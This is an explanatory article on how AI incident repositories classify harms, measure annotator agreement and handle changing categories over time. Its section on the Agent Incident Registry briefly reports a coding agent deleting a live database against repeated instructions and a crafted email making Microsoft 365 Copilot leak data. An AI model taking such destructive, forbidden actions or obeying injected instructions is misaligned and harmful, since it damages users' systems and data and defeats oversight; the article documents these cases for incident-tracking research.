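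A record could have more than one SEP category, and the biased classifier has codes for both discrimination and group fairness. Privacy and safety are both under performance, where a newcomer would not expect them, so a chatbot that harmed a user's mental health would count as a performance failure. Krawczyk and colleagues describe privacy as part of the ethics domain, although the matrix they reproduce puts it under performance.

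The relaunch made SEP one option in a Taxonomy Library. Organisations can add their own schemes in a standard format and map AVID's records to them. Majumdar mentions several schemes that users can already choose, which serve different purposes. One of the new reports describes a path traversal flaw in DB-GPT, a tool for working with databases. This type of flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the folder the software is supposed to use.

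| Scheme | What it describes | How the DB-GPT flaw might appear |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | The kind of failure | Security: software vulnerability |
| Lifecycle view | The stage of development | Deployment |
| CVSS | Severity | A score from 0 to 10 |
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's method | A technique for attacking AI systems |
| A company's own scheme | Whatever the company needs | The team responsible for the repair |

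The library suits practical work. A security team can sort flaws by severity, and a policy team can sort the same flaws by the regulations they might breach, without either waiting for AVID's maintainers to change SEP. If a company finds that its own categories don't work, it can revise them without altering the evidence in the records.

The drawback is that AVID no longer has one scheme that everyone must use. If one researcher reports that 60% of records concern security and another reports 40%, they may have used different definitions of security. A crosswalk won't always help, because a severity score can't be converted into a type of failure. Some records may also lack codes in the scheme a researcher wants. For example, entries imported from the CVE list often come with a severity score, but a report of biased output may not have one.

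MIT's team, by contrast, kept the same two taxonomies for its whole collection. Its users can compare subjects directly, but anyone who needs different categories has to recode the risks. AVID's users have more freedom but have to check more before they count anything. To compare old and new records, they need to pick one scheme, find which records are already coded in it, and classify the rest themselves.

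## Assigning categories and measuring agreement

AIID, like AVID, offers several taxonomies for the same records, but its users mostly work with labels that someone else has assigned. A label such as "unintentional" is one annotator's reading of some news articles, and another annotator might have chosen differently, but in a downloaded table it looks like a fact about the incident.

### What each taxonomy records

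The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *List of taxonomies* has three entries: CSET's AI Harm taxonomy, the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, and the MIT taxonomies, which cover both cause and domain. AIID holds the contributors responsible for the taxonomies. AIAAIC has a separate harm taxonomy.

Sidhu and colleagues divide AIID's taxonomies into those that classify the harm (CSET's taxonomy and the MIT domain taxonomy) and those that classify the reasons for it (GMF and the MIT causal taxonomy). The MIT domain taxonomy fits this division only loosely. Mylius (2025) points out in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that it describes types of risk and has no categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage. A fatal driverless car crash and a delivery robot scratching a parked car would probably both get the label "lack of capability or robustness".

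According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, CSET's annotators look for four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between that harm and the system's behaviour. Some incidents in the database lack at least one of these, and excluding them reduces some counts more than others. Incidents in the information and communication sector fall from 82 to 59, while those involving different treatment by race fall from 43 to 37.

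GMF annotators start with a system's purpose, then work out the technology it probably used and the technical fault that probably caused the harm. The MIT causal taxonomy is simpler, with one label each for entity, intent and timing.

AIAAIC's taxonomy covers who was hurt and how. Abercrombie and colleagues divide harm into nine types:

- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
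- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

The categories contain 69 specific harms. Annotators can choose as many as apply and mark each as "actual" if the sources explicitly say it happened, or "potential" if the sources suggest it was reasonably likely.

### One incident under five taxonomies

In 2017, a Palestinian man posted a photo of himself with a bulldozer at a building site in a West Bank settlement, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. AIID lists this as Incident 72, with 26 reports. One of them, The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017), cites a Haaretz report that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

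*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, uses this case to demonstrate GMF, and the GMF codes below come from that paper. The other codes follow from each taxonomy's published definitions and are not official labels.

| Taxonomy | Question | Codes for Incident 72 | Where annotators could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm | What harm occurred? | AI system involved; direct link to the harm; identifiable victim; violation of civil liberties | Whether an arrest is also a tangible "loss" |
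| MIT domain | What type of risk was it? | AI system safety, failures and limitations: lack of capability or robustness | Three other subdomains also fit |
| GMF | What went wrong technically? | Goal: translation. Technology: neural network, distributional learning. Failure: distributional bias, limited training data | Which codes are "known" and which "potential" |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused it, was it intended, and when did it arise? | AI; unintentional; post-deployment | "Human", because the police acted on the translation |
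| AIAAIC | Who was hurt, and how? | A user; loss of the right to liberty and security; actual | Whether to add distress or damage to reputation |

Under the MIT domain taxonomy, an annotator can record only one subdomain for this incident, although several are plausible. The translation was false information, the software may have worked worse for Arabic speakers than for others, and the police relied too much on the translation. Each of these problems has its own subdomain and suggests a different remedy.

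CSET's field for autonomy has a similar problem. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* defines level 1 as a system that operates without simultaneous human oversight, and level 3 as one that gives information to a person who chooses whether to act on it. Facebook's software translated the post by itself, which suggests level 1, but the police then read the translation and decided to make an arrest, which suggests level 3. The level depends on whether the annotator is thinking of the translation or the arrest.

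For GMF, the annotator took the goal, translation, directly from the reports. The annotator then looked up other translation incidents in AIID, including one about gender bias in Google Translate, and considered what experts know about such systems. One report said that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation, so "neural network" was easy to support. Another passage said that Arabic's many dialects regularly cause mistakes. That makes "limited training data" a reasonable guess, but the quoted passages don't show that it caused this error.

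Looking up earlier incidents gives annotators useful context but also makes their judgements less independent. If an early annotator blames the wrong fault, later ones may copy that label. Agreement between annotators would then rise even as the labels became less accurate.

GMF also has no natural place for the police's failure to check the post, because it covers technical causes. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) divides harm into six mechanisms, including "AI failures" and "failures of human oversight", and notes that several can operate at once. Both of these apply to Incident 72, and the police's failure falls under the second.

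### How much of AIID has labels

| Taxonomy | Incidents with labels | Share of AIID | Who or what assigned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm | 214 in 2024 | About 28% in 2024; 15% of the spring 2026 total | Two people for each incident, with peer review |
| GMF | 188 in 2024 | About 25% in 2024; 13% of the spring 2026 total | Expert annotators |
| MIT causal and domain | 988 | 68% of the spring 2026 total | A language model |

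The figures for CSET and GMF come from Paeth and colleagues, and the spring 2026 shares for both assume that nobody has added labels since. That assumption is safe for CSET, which annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, according to its project page (CSET, 2023, later updated). The difference between 214 and nearly 300 may be incidents that were still under review or that CSET never published on AIID.

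The MIT total of 988 is the sum of the entity-label counts on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page: 699 for AI, 281 for humans and 8 for other. The counts for intent and timing each add up to the same total.

Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that no hosted taxonomy covers the full AI Incident Database (AIID). This is true of the labels now on AIID, but two taxonomies were earlier reported to cover every incident then in the database. AIID's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* announced that CSET had applied an earlier taxonomy to all of them, and in April 2025 Mylius reported running the MIT classifier on the full dataset. AIID probably held close to 988 incidents in April 2025, so the incidents that now lack MIT labels are probably the newest ones. The MIT tracker has continued to classify AIID's incidents on its own separate website.

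In a random sample, every incident has the same chance of selection, so differences between the sample and the whole are due to luck, and a researcher can calculate how large they are likely to be. The labelled incidents in a partly labelled database are not a random sample, because some incidents were less likely to be labelled than others. CSET's annotators stopped in June 2024, so later incidents had no chance of being labelled. Under GMF, an incident without a technical failure may be out of scope. Paeth and colleagues give deepfakes as an example, since the software often works as its user intends.

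These gaps can distort the results considerably. Autonomous driving is the most common known goal on the AI Incident Database's (AIID) *GMF* page, with 37 of the 188 incidents, or about a fifth. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for about a fifth of the incidents with MIT labels, but many of those involve no technical failure for a GMF annotator to record. Someone who used only GMF's labels to describe AIID would probably overstate the share of driving incidents and understate the share of scams.

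Hoffmann recognised this problem in CSET's own work. The six mechanisms came from nearly 300 incidents that CSET had already annotated and had not chosen at random, so Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 from a database of more than 1,200. A random sample of that size usually estimates a category's share to within about seven percentage points, but that margin does not apply to CSET's larger, non-random set.

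### How to measure agreement

Suppose two reviewers independently rate ten incidents as low, medium or high severity. Each number in the table is a count of incidents.

| | Reviewer B: low | Reviewer B: medium | Reviewer B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: low** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Reviewer A: medium** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Reviewer A: high** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

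Percentage agreement is the number of matching ratings divided by the total. The reviewers match on 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 incidents, so they agree 60% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each reviewer kept the same totals. Both reviewers chose low 40% of the time, medium 40% and high 20%, so pₑ = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

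Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. Quadratic weighted kappa is better for ordered categories because it penalises large disagreements more:

κ_w = 1 − (sum of w × observed counts) / (sum of w × counts expected by chance)

The weight *w* is the square of the distance between the two ratings. It is 0 for a match, 1 for low against medium, and 4 for low against high. The reviewers disagree by one step four times, for a weighted total of 4. Chance would produce 4.8 disagreements of one step and 1.6 of two steps, for a weighted total of 4.8 + 4 × 1.6 = 11.2. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 4 / 11.2 = 0.64.

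If two of the four disagreements had been between low and high, with the same totals for each reviewer, percentage agreement would still be 60% and Cohen's kappa 0.375, but quadratic weighted kappa would fall to 0.11.

With only ten incidents, a single rating can also change the result a great deal. Both reviewers rated three of the incidents low. If reviewer B had rated one of those three high, quadratic weighted kappa would have been 0.33 instead of 0.64, which is "fair" rather than "substantial" agreement on a common scale for interpreting kappa.

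Percentage agreement can be misleading when one category is very common. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, 958 are "post-deployment", as expected in a database of harm from systems in use. Two annotators who assigned timing labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 94% of the time. They would agree about 67% of the time over all three causal questions, but only about 22% of the time for the seven domains. Agreement of 70% would therefore be poor for the causal taxonomy and fairly good for the domains.

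### The MIT tracker's pilot study

Mylius's first version of the tracker made two calls to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the MIT categories. In the second, it rated severity from the list of harms alone, because commentary in the articles had contributed to errors. The model also recorded a short reason for each decision so that people could investigate mistakes.

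The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm. The types come from CSET's work, but the tracker team added its own measurable criteria. In Mylius's spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and some ratings were further off.

In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a more careful test. The team chose ten AIID incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports independently and classified each incident under five taxonomies. They followed the same instructions as the models and could not use outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating.

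The team compared eight models with this consensus: four of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. The human baseline was the level of agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion.

| Taxonomy | Ratings by each reviewer | Main measure | Models with the original prompt |
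|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Quadratic weighted kappa; human baseline 0.31 | Several met or beat the baseline, led by Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Quadratic weighted kappa; human baseline 0.56 | Much worse than the baseline, with four negative scores |
| MIT causal | 30 | Exact match | All eight comfortably beat the baseline |
| MIT domain | 10 | Exact match | Most were near the baseline; Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it |
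| MIT subdomain | 10 | Exact match | Some fell short by about one incident |

The four models with negative scores on the EU AI Act were Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Models had to assign each incident to one of the Act's four risk tiers (unacceptable, high, limited or minimal). The team suggests two possible explanations, that the human baseline was relatively high and that the models struggled to tell the tiers apart. Only the second can account for a negative score, because a negative score means the model did worse than chance, however well the humans agreed.

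The task is awkward because the Act mainly classifies systems by their use, not by the harm in a particular incident. The translation tool in Incident 72 might be minimal risk when used on social media, but could be high risk when police use its output as evidence.

To improve the results, the team had Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning, especially where their answers differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

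Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model, averaging 94% consistency when the team ran each model three times on the same incidents. Haiku 4.5 averaged 69% but was among the best on severity, so a model can score well against the consensus and still give different answers to the same question.

### Why the human baseline is weak evidence

A score of 0.31 means that the two reviewers agreed on how serious the harms were only slightly more than they would by chance, so a model that matches it meets a low standard. The 100 severity ratings also come from only ten incidents, and most incidents involve few of the ten types of harm, so the score could depend on a small number of ratings.

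The comparison also favours the models, because the team measured the reviewers against each other but the models against the consensus. Suppose the reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and settle the other four by adopting one reviewer's answer or the other's. On average, each reviewer will match the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches it on seven would beat the "human baseline" of six but do worse than the average reviewer. A fairer test would have a third person label the incidents independently and compare that person with the consensus too.

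The reviewers and the models could agree perfectly on a label and all be wrong if the articles left out an important fact or the instructions defined a category badly.

The result after the prompt changes is weaker still, because the team wrote the clarifications in response to errors on these ten incidents and then tested them on the same ten. The changes may have improved the model's handling of the EU AI Act in general, or they may only have fixed those particular answers. Choosing the best of six prompts also makes a lucky result more likely. If a model gets 60% of incidents right on average and none of the six prompts makes any difference, the chance that at least one scores eight or more out of ten is about two in three, assuming the six tests are independent. Because they used the same incidents, the true chance would be lower, but it could still be considerable.

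The MIT team acknowledges most of these limits. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, and says that the sample was small and that more reviewers would make the consensus more reliable. It also notes that the models had to choose a single category, and suggests that they could score each category's relevance instead. That would suit incidents like Incident 72, where several subdomains apply.

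The team plans to run a larger study and reclassify all of AIID. Because it developed the new prompt on the pilot sample, it will keep a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for checking the tracker. The larger study is needed to confirm the team's conclusion that the models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". The pilot does provide good evidence that the original prompt was unsuitable for classifying incidents under the EU AI Act.

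### AIAAIC's annotation tests

From February to April 2024, AIAAIC's working group tested its harm taxonomy in nine rounds and made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. The group built a tool that displayed each annotator's choices and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Alpha suits a volunteer project because it works with any number of annotators, even if some skip incidents.

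Abercrombie and colleagues expected the average alpha to rise as the working group revised its definitions. They describe the annotation as crowdsourced, but the group's own members did it, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy. A rising alpha could therefore mean that the definitions had become clearer, or that the same people had learned to interpret them in the same way. Distinguishing between these explanations would require new annotators.

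Annotation counts are also easy to mistake for incident counts. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) analysed 816 AIAAIC annotations from 14 March to 11 April 2024, almost certainly from the same tests. They report 40 "incidents" in which violations of human rights and civil liberties affected vulnerable groups. The tests covered only 39 incidents, so some of the 40 must be repeated annotations of the same event. An incident annotated by ten people would count far more in this analysis than one annotated by two.

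### What annotators disagree about most

The studies use different measures, so they can't be used to rank every type of category precisely, but the evidence suggests that people have the most trouble with intangible harm and severity. Intangible harm is hard to observe, and Paeth and colleagues add that CSET's annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to their work. Mylius found more variation in qualitative severity ratings than in quantitative ones. Annotators can record the number of deaths if the reports give it, but they have no obvious unit for damage to democratic norms.

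Technical causes are hard to label because outsiders rarely know them. When Pittaras and McGregor had annotated about 12% of AIID, their labels were split roughly evenly between "known" and "potential". Intent can be just as hard to establish. A company may have planned a harmful outcome, ignored an obvious danger or failed to foresee it, and its internal discussions are usually private. In such borderline cases, Hoffmann assumes that the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This makes the labels more consistent but increases the count of unintentional harm.

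Some disagreements come from badly written instructions. One CSET field records whether an incident was a test by developers in *operational* conditions. Under the definition on AIID's page, annotators should answer both "yes" and "no" if the test took place in controlled conditions. Someone seems to have copied part of the definition from the previous question. CSET's separate annotation guide may have the correct wording, but anyone relying on the page could not answer consistently.

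People and language models may also struggle with different categories. In the MIT pilot, the reviewers agreed more closely on the EU AI Act than on severity, but several models did well on severity and worse than chance on the Act. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model's labels are reliable just because people find the category easy. The safest course is to have two people independently relabel a random sample of the incidents being studied. If about 80% of the labels are accurate, a sample of 60 will usually estimate that figure to within ten percentage points.

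## Changing the categories without breaking the series

Relabelling a sample of incidents can show whether today's labels are reliable, but not whether a label from 2021 means the same as one from 2026. The repositories have changed their definitions, their vocabulary and the people or models that apply them. Any of these changes can cause what statisticians call a break in the series, a jump or dip in a chart that can appear even if AI systems did as much harm as before.

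### Three causes of category drift

The most visible cause of drift is a rewritten definition. Before November 2024, AIM used a definition in OECD's *Event Registry data* that allowed an event to be an incident if a system merely deviated from its expected performance. The current definition requires one of a list of harms, so a harmless malfunction could have been an incident in October 2024 but not in December.

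The contents of a category also change when people or models apply the same definition differently. For example, in the MIT tracker's pilot study, some models judged the EU AI Act's risk levels less accurately than others, despite identical instructions. If the tracker's developers switched models, the number of "high risk" incidents could change suddenly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43% of the wrong labels were too high and 57% too low, so totals might change less than individual labels.

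The third cause is a change in the events themselves. AIID's short definition of an incident has barely changed since 2022, but the kinds of incidents it records have. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

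Changes in who submits reports can look like changes in the incidents themselves. According to the AI Incident Database in 2021, people at the Partnership on AI's member organisations had submitted much of its original data, which was partly why companies such as Google and Facebook were among the most reported.

Analysts are trying to find real changes in events, so they should leave those in the data and correct for the effects of a new definition or a new annotator, which are not evidence about harm.

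### AIID's new record types in 2022

When AIID introduced issues and variants, its queue included at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. Editors were waiting for a known misidentification before creating an incident. McGregor and colleagues point out that the editors could instead have treated the system's existence as a violation of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The issue category let editors publish such reports without deciding whether the system's existence counted as an incident.

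Issues probably had little effect on the incident count, because most of the reports had been waiting in the queue. Variants had a larger effect. AIID had slightly over 400 incidents in December 2022, after more than doubling that year, and McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to make the curve "vertical". By spring 2026 the database had 1,460 incidents, or about 320 new ones a year. Limited editing time explains some of this modest growth, but variants would have slowed it even with unlimited staff. Editors file repeated failures under the first incident, so a product's incident count can stay flat while the product harms more and more people.

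The definition of a variant has also loosened. In 2022, a variant had to share "the same causative factors" as the original incident, but Version 2 of AIID's guide requires only "substantially similar" ones. The guide's version history gives no date for this change, so an analyst can't tell which wording editors used for a record from 2024.

### CSET's two editions

CSET's first taxonomy appeared on AIID in July 2021 and covers about 100 incidents. In June 2022, CSET began the second edition, which uses different questions.

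| Subject | First edition | Second edition | Can a user convert the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | One overall rating, from negligible to critical, that also covers near misses | No overall severity rating | No |
| Near misses | Harm caused, near miss or unclear | Separates actual harm from imminent and non-imminent harm, for tangible harm only | Partly |
| Autonomy | High, medium or low | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Mostly |
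| Intent | Did the system act roughly as someone responsible for it expected? | Did someone develop or deploy the system to do harm? | No |
| Psychological harm | One of the harm types | No field of its own | No |

The autonomy labels are the easiest to match. "High" corresponds to level 1 and "low" to level 3, so a user who assumed level 3 was the most autonomous would get the results backwards.

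Intent is harder to match across the two editions. Suppose a company's hiring software ranks applicants as its managers expect, and the ranking discriminates against women. The first edition would classify this as "deliberate or expected". Under the second, the answer would probably be that nobody designed the system to do harm. A chart that joined the two editions could therefore show a fall in intentional harm caused only by the change in the question.

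The first edition applies the label "psychological harm" to 18 incidents. The second doesn't use the label, so someone who searched for it would conclude that this harm had disappeared just as public use of chatbots was growing rapidly. The MIT tracker later added psychological harm to its own severity scale.

CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* describes a design that can limit such breaks by separating a general framework of definitions from the customised version that annotators apply to a particular source. CSET can then revise the detailed fields for AIID without changing its basic elements of harm.

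The AI Incident Database has kept the first edition's labels online, but its *CSETv0* page introduces that taxonomy as "the second edition", apparently because someone copied the text from its successor, and the database's list of taxonomies omits the first edition. The old labels are still useful because incidents labeled under both editions can help show how the revision affected the counts.

### Version 2 of AIID's guide

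In the October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the tag "AI agent systems" only when the evidence shows a system taking consequential, multi-step action through tools, permissions or delegated authority. Access to a tool isn't enough, and neither is a company calling its product an agent.

The guide also adds "epistemic integrity" to the list of things an incident can harm. Editors use this tag when an incident materially impairs the ability of a particular audience, institution or process to know, verify or reason from reliable information. An older record of an election deepfake might meet this definition but lack the tag, so someone searching by tag could conclude that AI began damaging epistemic integrity in 2026.

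New vocabulary doesn't explain every rise in reported incidents. The AI Incident Database (2026) reported a "pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents" in its roundup for February to April 2026, months before Version 2 came out. But Version 2 is partly a record of editors' existing habits, so they may already have been looking for and tagging such cases.

Merging tags can also change a total without any new incident. Suppose "AI agents" has 30 incidents and "AI agent systems" has 25, with five incidents in both. If editors merge the first tag into the second, the second tag's total rises from 25 to 50. Corrections can change totals too. If editors find "ChatGPT" in the developer field, they should move it to the systems field and enter OpenAI as the developer. This could raise OpenAI's total, even if the incidents happened years earlier.

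Editors add a missing system tag to an old record only if the evidence is already clear, the tag is relevant to the edit they are making, or they are carrying out a planned audit. Removing uninformative "Unknown" tags, merging clear duplicates and moving misplaced products are high priority, and adding missing system tags is medium priority. This is a sensible use of two editors' time, but older agent incidents may remain untagged for years.

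### AIM's new method in November 2024

AIM replaced its definition, its model and its categories at the same time.

| | Before November 2024 | Since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What an incident is | An unexpected or unintended event that leads to harm, potential harm or a deviation from expected performance | An event in which an AI system leads to a listed harm |
| What a hazard is | The lowest level of severity | A separate class from incidents |
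| What counts as AI | Any system that takes over part of a decision, including simple statistical credit scoring | A machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs |
| What the model reads | Single sentences, plus the next two when assigning categories | Event summaries and article text |
| Types of harm for each event | One | One or more |

The old definition of an incident fits deliberate misuse poorly, because a deepfake scam is neither unexpected nor unintended by the scammer. The new definition covers any use that leads to a listed harm. A rise in recorded AI fraud after 2024 could therefore come partly from the change in definition.

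AIM can also now list a case under more than one type of harm. Under the old method, a scam that took a victim's money and damaged their reputation had to go under one heading. It can now go under both, so reputational harm could become more common in the data without any change in the cases.

The old classifier was trained on 1,762 examples. In a test on 245 incidents and 94 other examples, it found 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the examples it flagged were incidents. The 89% may not hold for the news, where incidents are a much smaller share than the almost three-quarters in the test. The two percentages imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 other examples, although its developers had chosen these to resemble incidents. It also assigned the right type of harm only 57% of the time, so an old chart of harm types is weak evidence about the years it covers.

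The OECD is applying the new method to its older entries, which should partly repair the break in the series. It describes these entries as incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. If the OECD re-examines only those, it can remove the old classifier's false alarms but can't recover the incidents it missed. The early years would then lose entries without gaining any, so a rise measured from before November 2024 to after it, such as the one the OECD reports, would look steeper than it was.

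AIM has changed again since then. By early October 2026, explanations on the OECD's monitor mentioned an undocumented label, "Complementary Information". If the models use it to exclude follow-up stories that they would once have accepted, AIM's count will fall, and outsiders won't know where to mark the break in the series.

### AIAAIC's revisions and the MIT tracker's new scale

AIAAIC's working group revised its harm definitions while testing them in early 2024. Abercrombie and colleagues published their paper on 1 July and revised it on 9 November. Vei and colleagues say they chose AIAAIC's data partly for its "stable harm taxonomy", but their annotations date from March and April, when the group was still testing the definitions. Some of the variation between annotations may therefore come from changes in the definitions' wording. Numbering the versions of a taxonomy solves this problem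 only if each annotation records which version was used.

The MIT tracker has changed both its model and its categories. By the 2026 pilot, it was using Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, a month after Mylius announced the tracker's first labels, so the developers had changed models at least once. They now plan to reclassify every incident with another model and new prompts. Using one method for all years is a good way to remove a break in the series, provided that they also keep the old labels so that others can reproduce studies that used them.

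The tracker's severity scale has also grown. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 types of harm: the original ten plus psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The June pilot covered only the original ten, so it didn't test how well models rate the three new ones. Another MIT AI Risk Initiative page still gives the number as ten.

That page lets users sort incidents by their highest severity score. If the original ten scores stay the same, adding three more can raise an incident's highest score but never lower it. The number of incidents with a score of "severe" or "catastrophic" could therefore rise even if nothing worse had happened.

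### How long new categories take

New categories appear after the harms they describe. The earliest record in the Agent Incident Registry, which catalogues agent failures and vulnerabilities, concerns a bot from 2022 that selected and published text without human approval. OWASP published its list of security risks for agents in December 2025, and AIID's guide set out rules for the "AI agent systems" tag in October 2026.

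Some of this lag is useful, because a category based on a single case in 2022 might have fit that bot but described later agents poorly. But until the category exists, curators put new cases under older headings or leave them out. Once editors add it, several years of cases may appear at once if they backfill it, or the earlier years may look empty if they don't.

Changes take even longer to reach repositories that borrow their categories. AIID's list of taxonomies still gives the MIT scheme 23 categories, omitting the one for interacting AI systems added in April 2025. A low count of such incidents on AIID would therefore be weak evidence that they are rare.

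### A new registry for agent failures

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry in 2026 because existing repositories didn't consistently record how agents fail. They wanted to know whether the agent itself acted, how much autonomy it had, which tools it could use, what triggered the event and whether any safeguard worked. AIID's optional taxonomies cover autonomy and technical causes, but no general repository required all of these details.

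In 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The registry records this case as actual harm. The same year, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but they documented no harm to a customer. The registry records that case as a demonstrated capability.

The team searched 17 types of source and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 duplicates to reach 487 records. Each record needed a retrievable source and an exact supporting quotation. The team excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they lacked a retrievable source.

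The new fields have already been useful. In 92 records, an agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of these failures caused actual harm. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, doesn't cover such failures because every test involves an attacker's instructions. A developer whose agent passed every test would still know little about whether it might delete a database by itself.

The fields can also mislead when the groups being compared contain different mixes of record types. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, the share with actual harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. Many of the assistant records are vulnerability disclosures, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each autonomy group in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous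 agents.

A repository can add a field, but its maintainers may be unable to fill it in if companies don't publish the relevant facts. The registry has no information about tool access for any of its 487 records, and in 390 cases the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked.

Starting a new registry left AIID's own series intact but created another set of overlapping records with different rules. For example, the registry excludes deepfakes and most automated decisions about eligibility. The team discloses in the paper that it has a conflict of interest because its employer sells security products for agents. An independent process for correcting records was planned but not yet running when the team froze the data.

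### Comparability ratios

Health statisticians face the same problem with causes of death. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) changes about every 10 to 20 years, and each revision moves some deaths from one category to another, as the National Center for Health Statistics' *Comparability Ratio* explains. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth starting with deaths in 1999.

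To measure the effect, coders classified the same deaths under both revisions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines the comparability ratio for each cause as:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new scheme / deaths under the old scheme

The first results came from a large sample of 1996 death certificates (CDC, 2001), and a public file from the comparability work contains 2,318,212 records. The comparability ratio for septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood, was 1.19, and Wisconsin recorded 317 deaths from it in 1998. According to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death*, analysts should multiply that number by the ratio, which gives 377, before comparing it with 1999. Without this step, the state would seem to have about 60 extra deaths in 1999.

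A coding change can also hide a real trend, as the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Caution on Assessing Trends in Causes of Death* warns. If septicaemia deaths had really fallen by 16% in 1999, the new codes, which raised the count by 19%, would have cancelled the fall almost exactly (0.84 × 1.19 = 1.00).

The same method would work for AI incidents. Suppose a repository broadens its definition of "agent failure", and annotators classify a random sample of 200 older incidents under both the old and new definitions. The numbers in this example are invented.

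| | New definition: agent failure | New definition: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old definition: agent failure** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Old definition: something else** | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| **Total** | 65 | 135 | 200 |

The category grows from 50 cases to 65, so the ratio is 65 / 50 = 1.30. If the repository recorded 100 agent failures in the last year of the old definition and 130 in the first year of the new one, failures appear to rise by 30%. But adjusting the earlier year's count to the new definition gives 100 × 1.30 = 130, the same as the later year's count.

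### When the ratio fails

A sample of 200 gives only a rough ratio. In the invented example, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.5, so the change in agent failures could be anything from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The adjustment shows that the 30% rise is unreliable, but it doesn't prove that nothing changed.

The ratio also depends on the mix of cases. In the sample, 90% of the old agent failures stayed in the category, and about 13% of the other incidents joined it. If in another year half of the 200 incidents were agent failures under the old definition, then at the same rates 90 would stay and about 13 would join, for a ratio of only 1.03. Multiplying that year's count by 1.30 would overstate it by about a quarter. A ratio from one year can therefore be wrong for another when the events are changing quickly, as they are with AI.

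A completely new category, such as MIT's subdomain for interacting AI systems, has an old count of zero, so the ratio can't be calculated. Annotators can still look for such cases in older records, but only if the sources contain enough detail. A news story from 2023 might not mention whether a chatbot could use tools, because few readers would have cared.

When a repository changes its admission rules, annotators need to double-code a sample that includes rejected cases. If they double-code only accepted records, they will miss cases that the old rule rejected and the new one would admit. To compare AIM's two methods properly, the OECD would have to run both on the same stream of news events, including those that neither selected.

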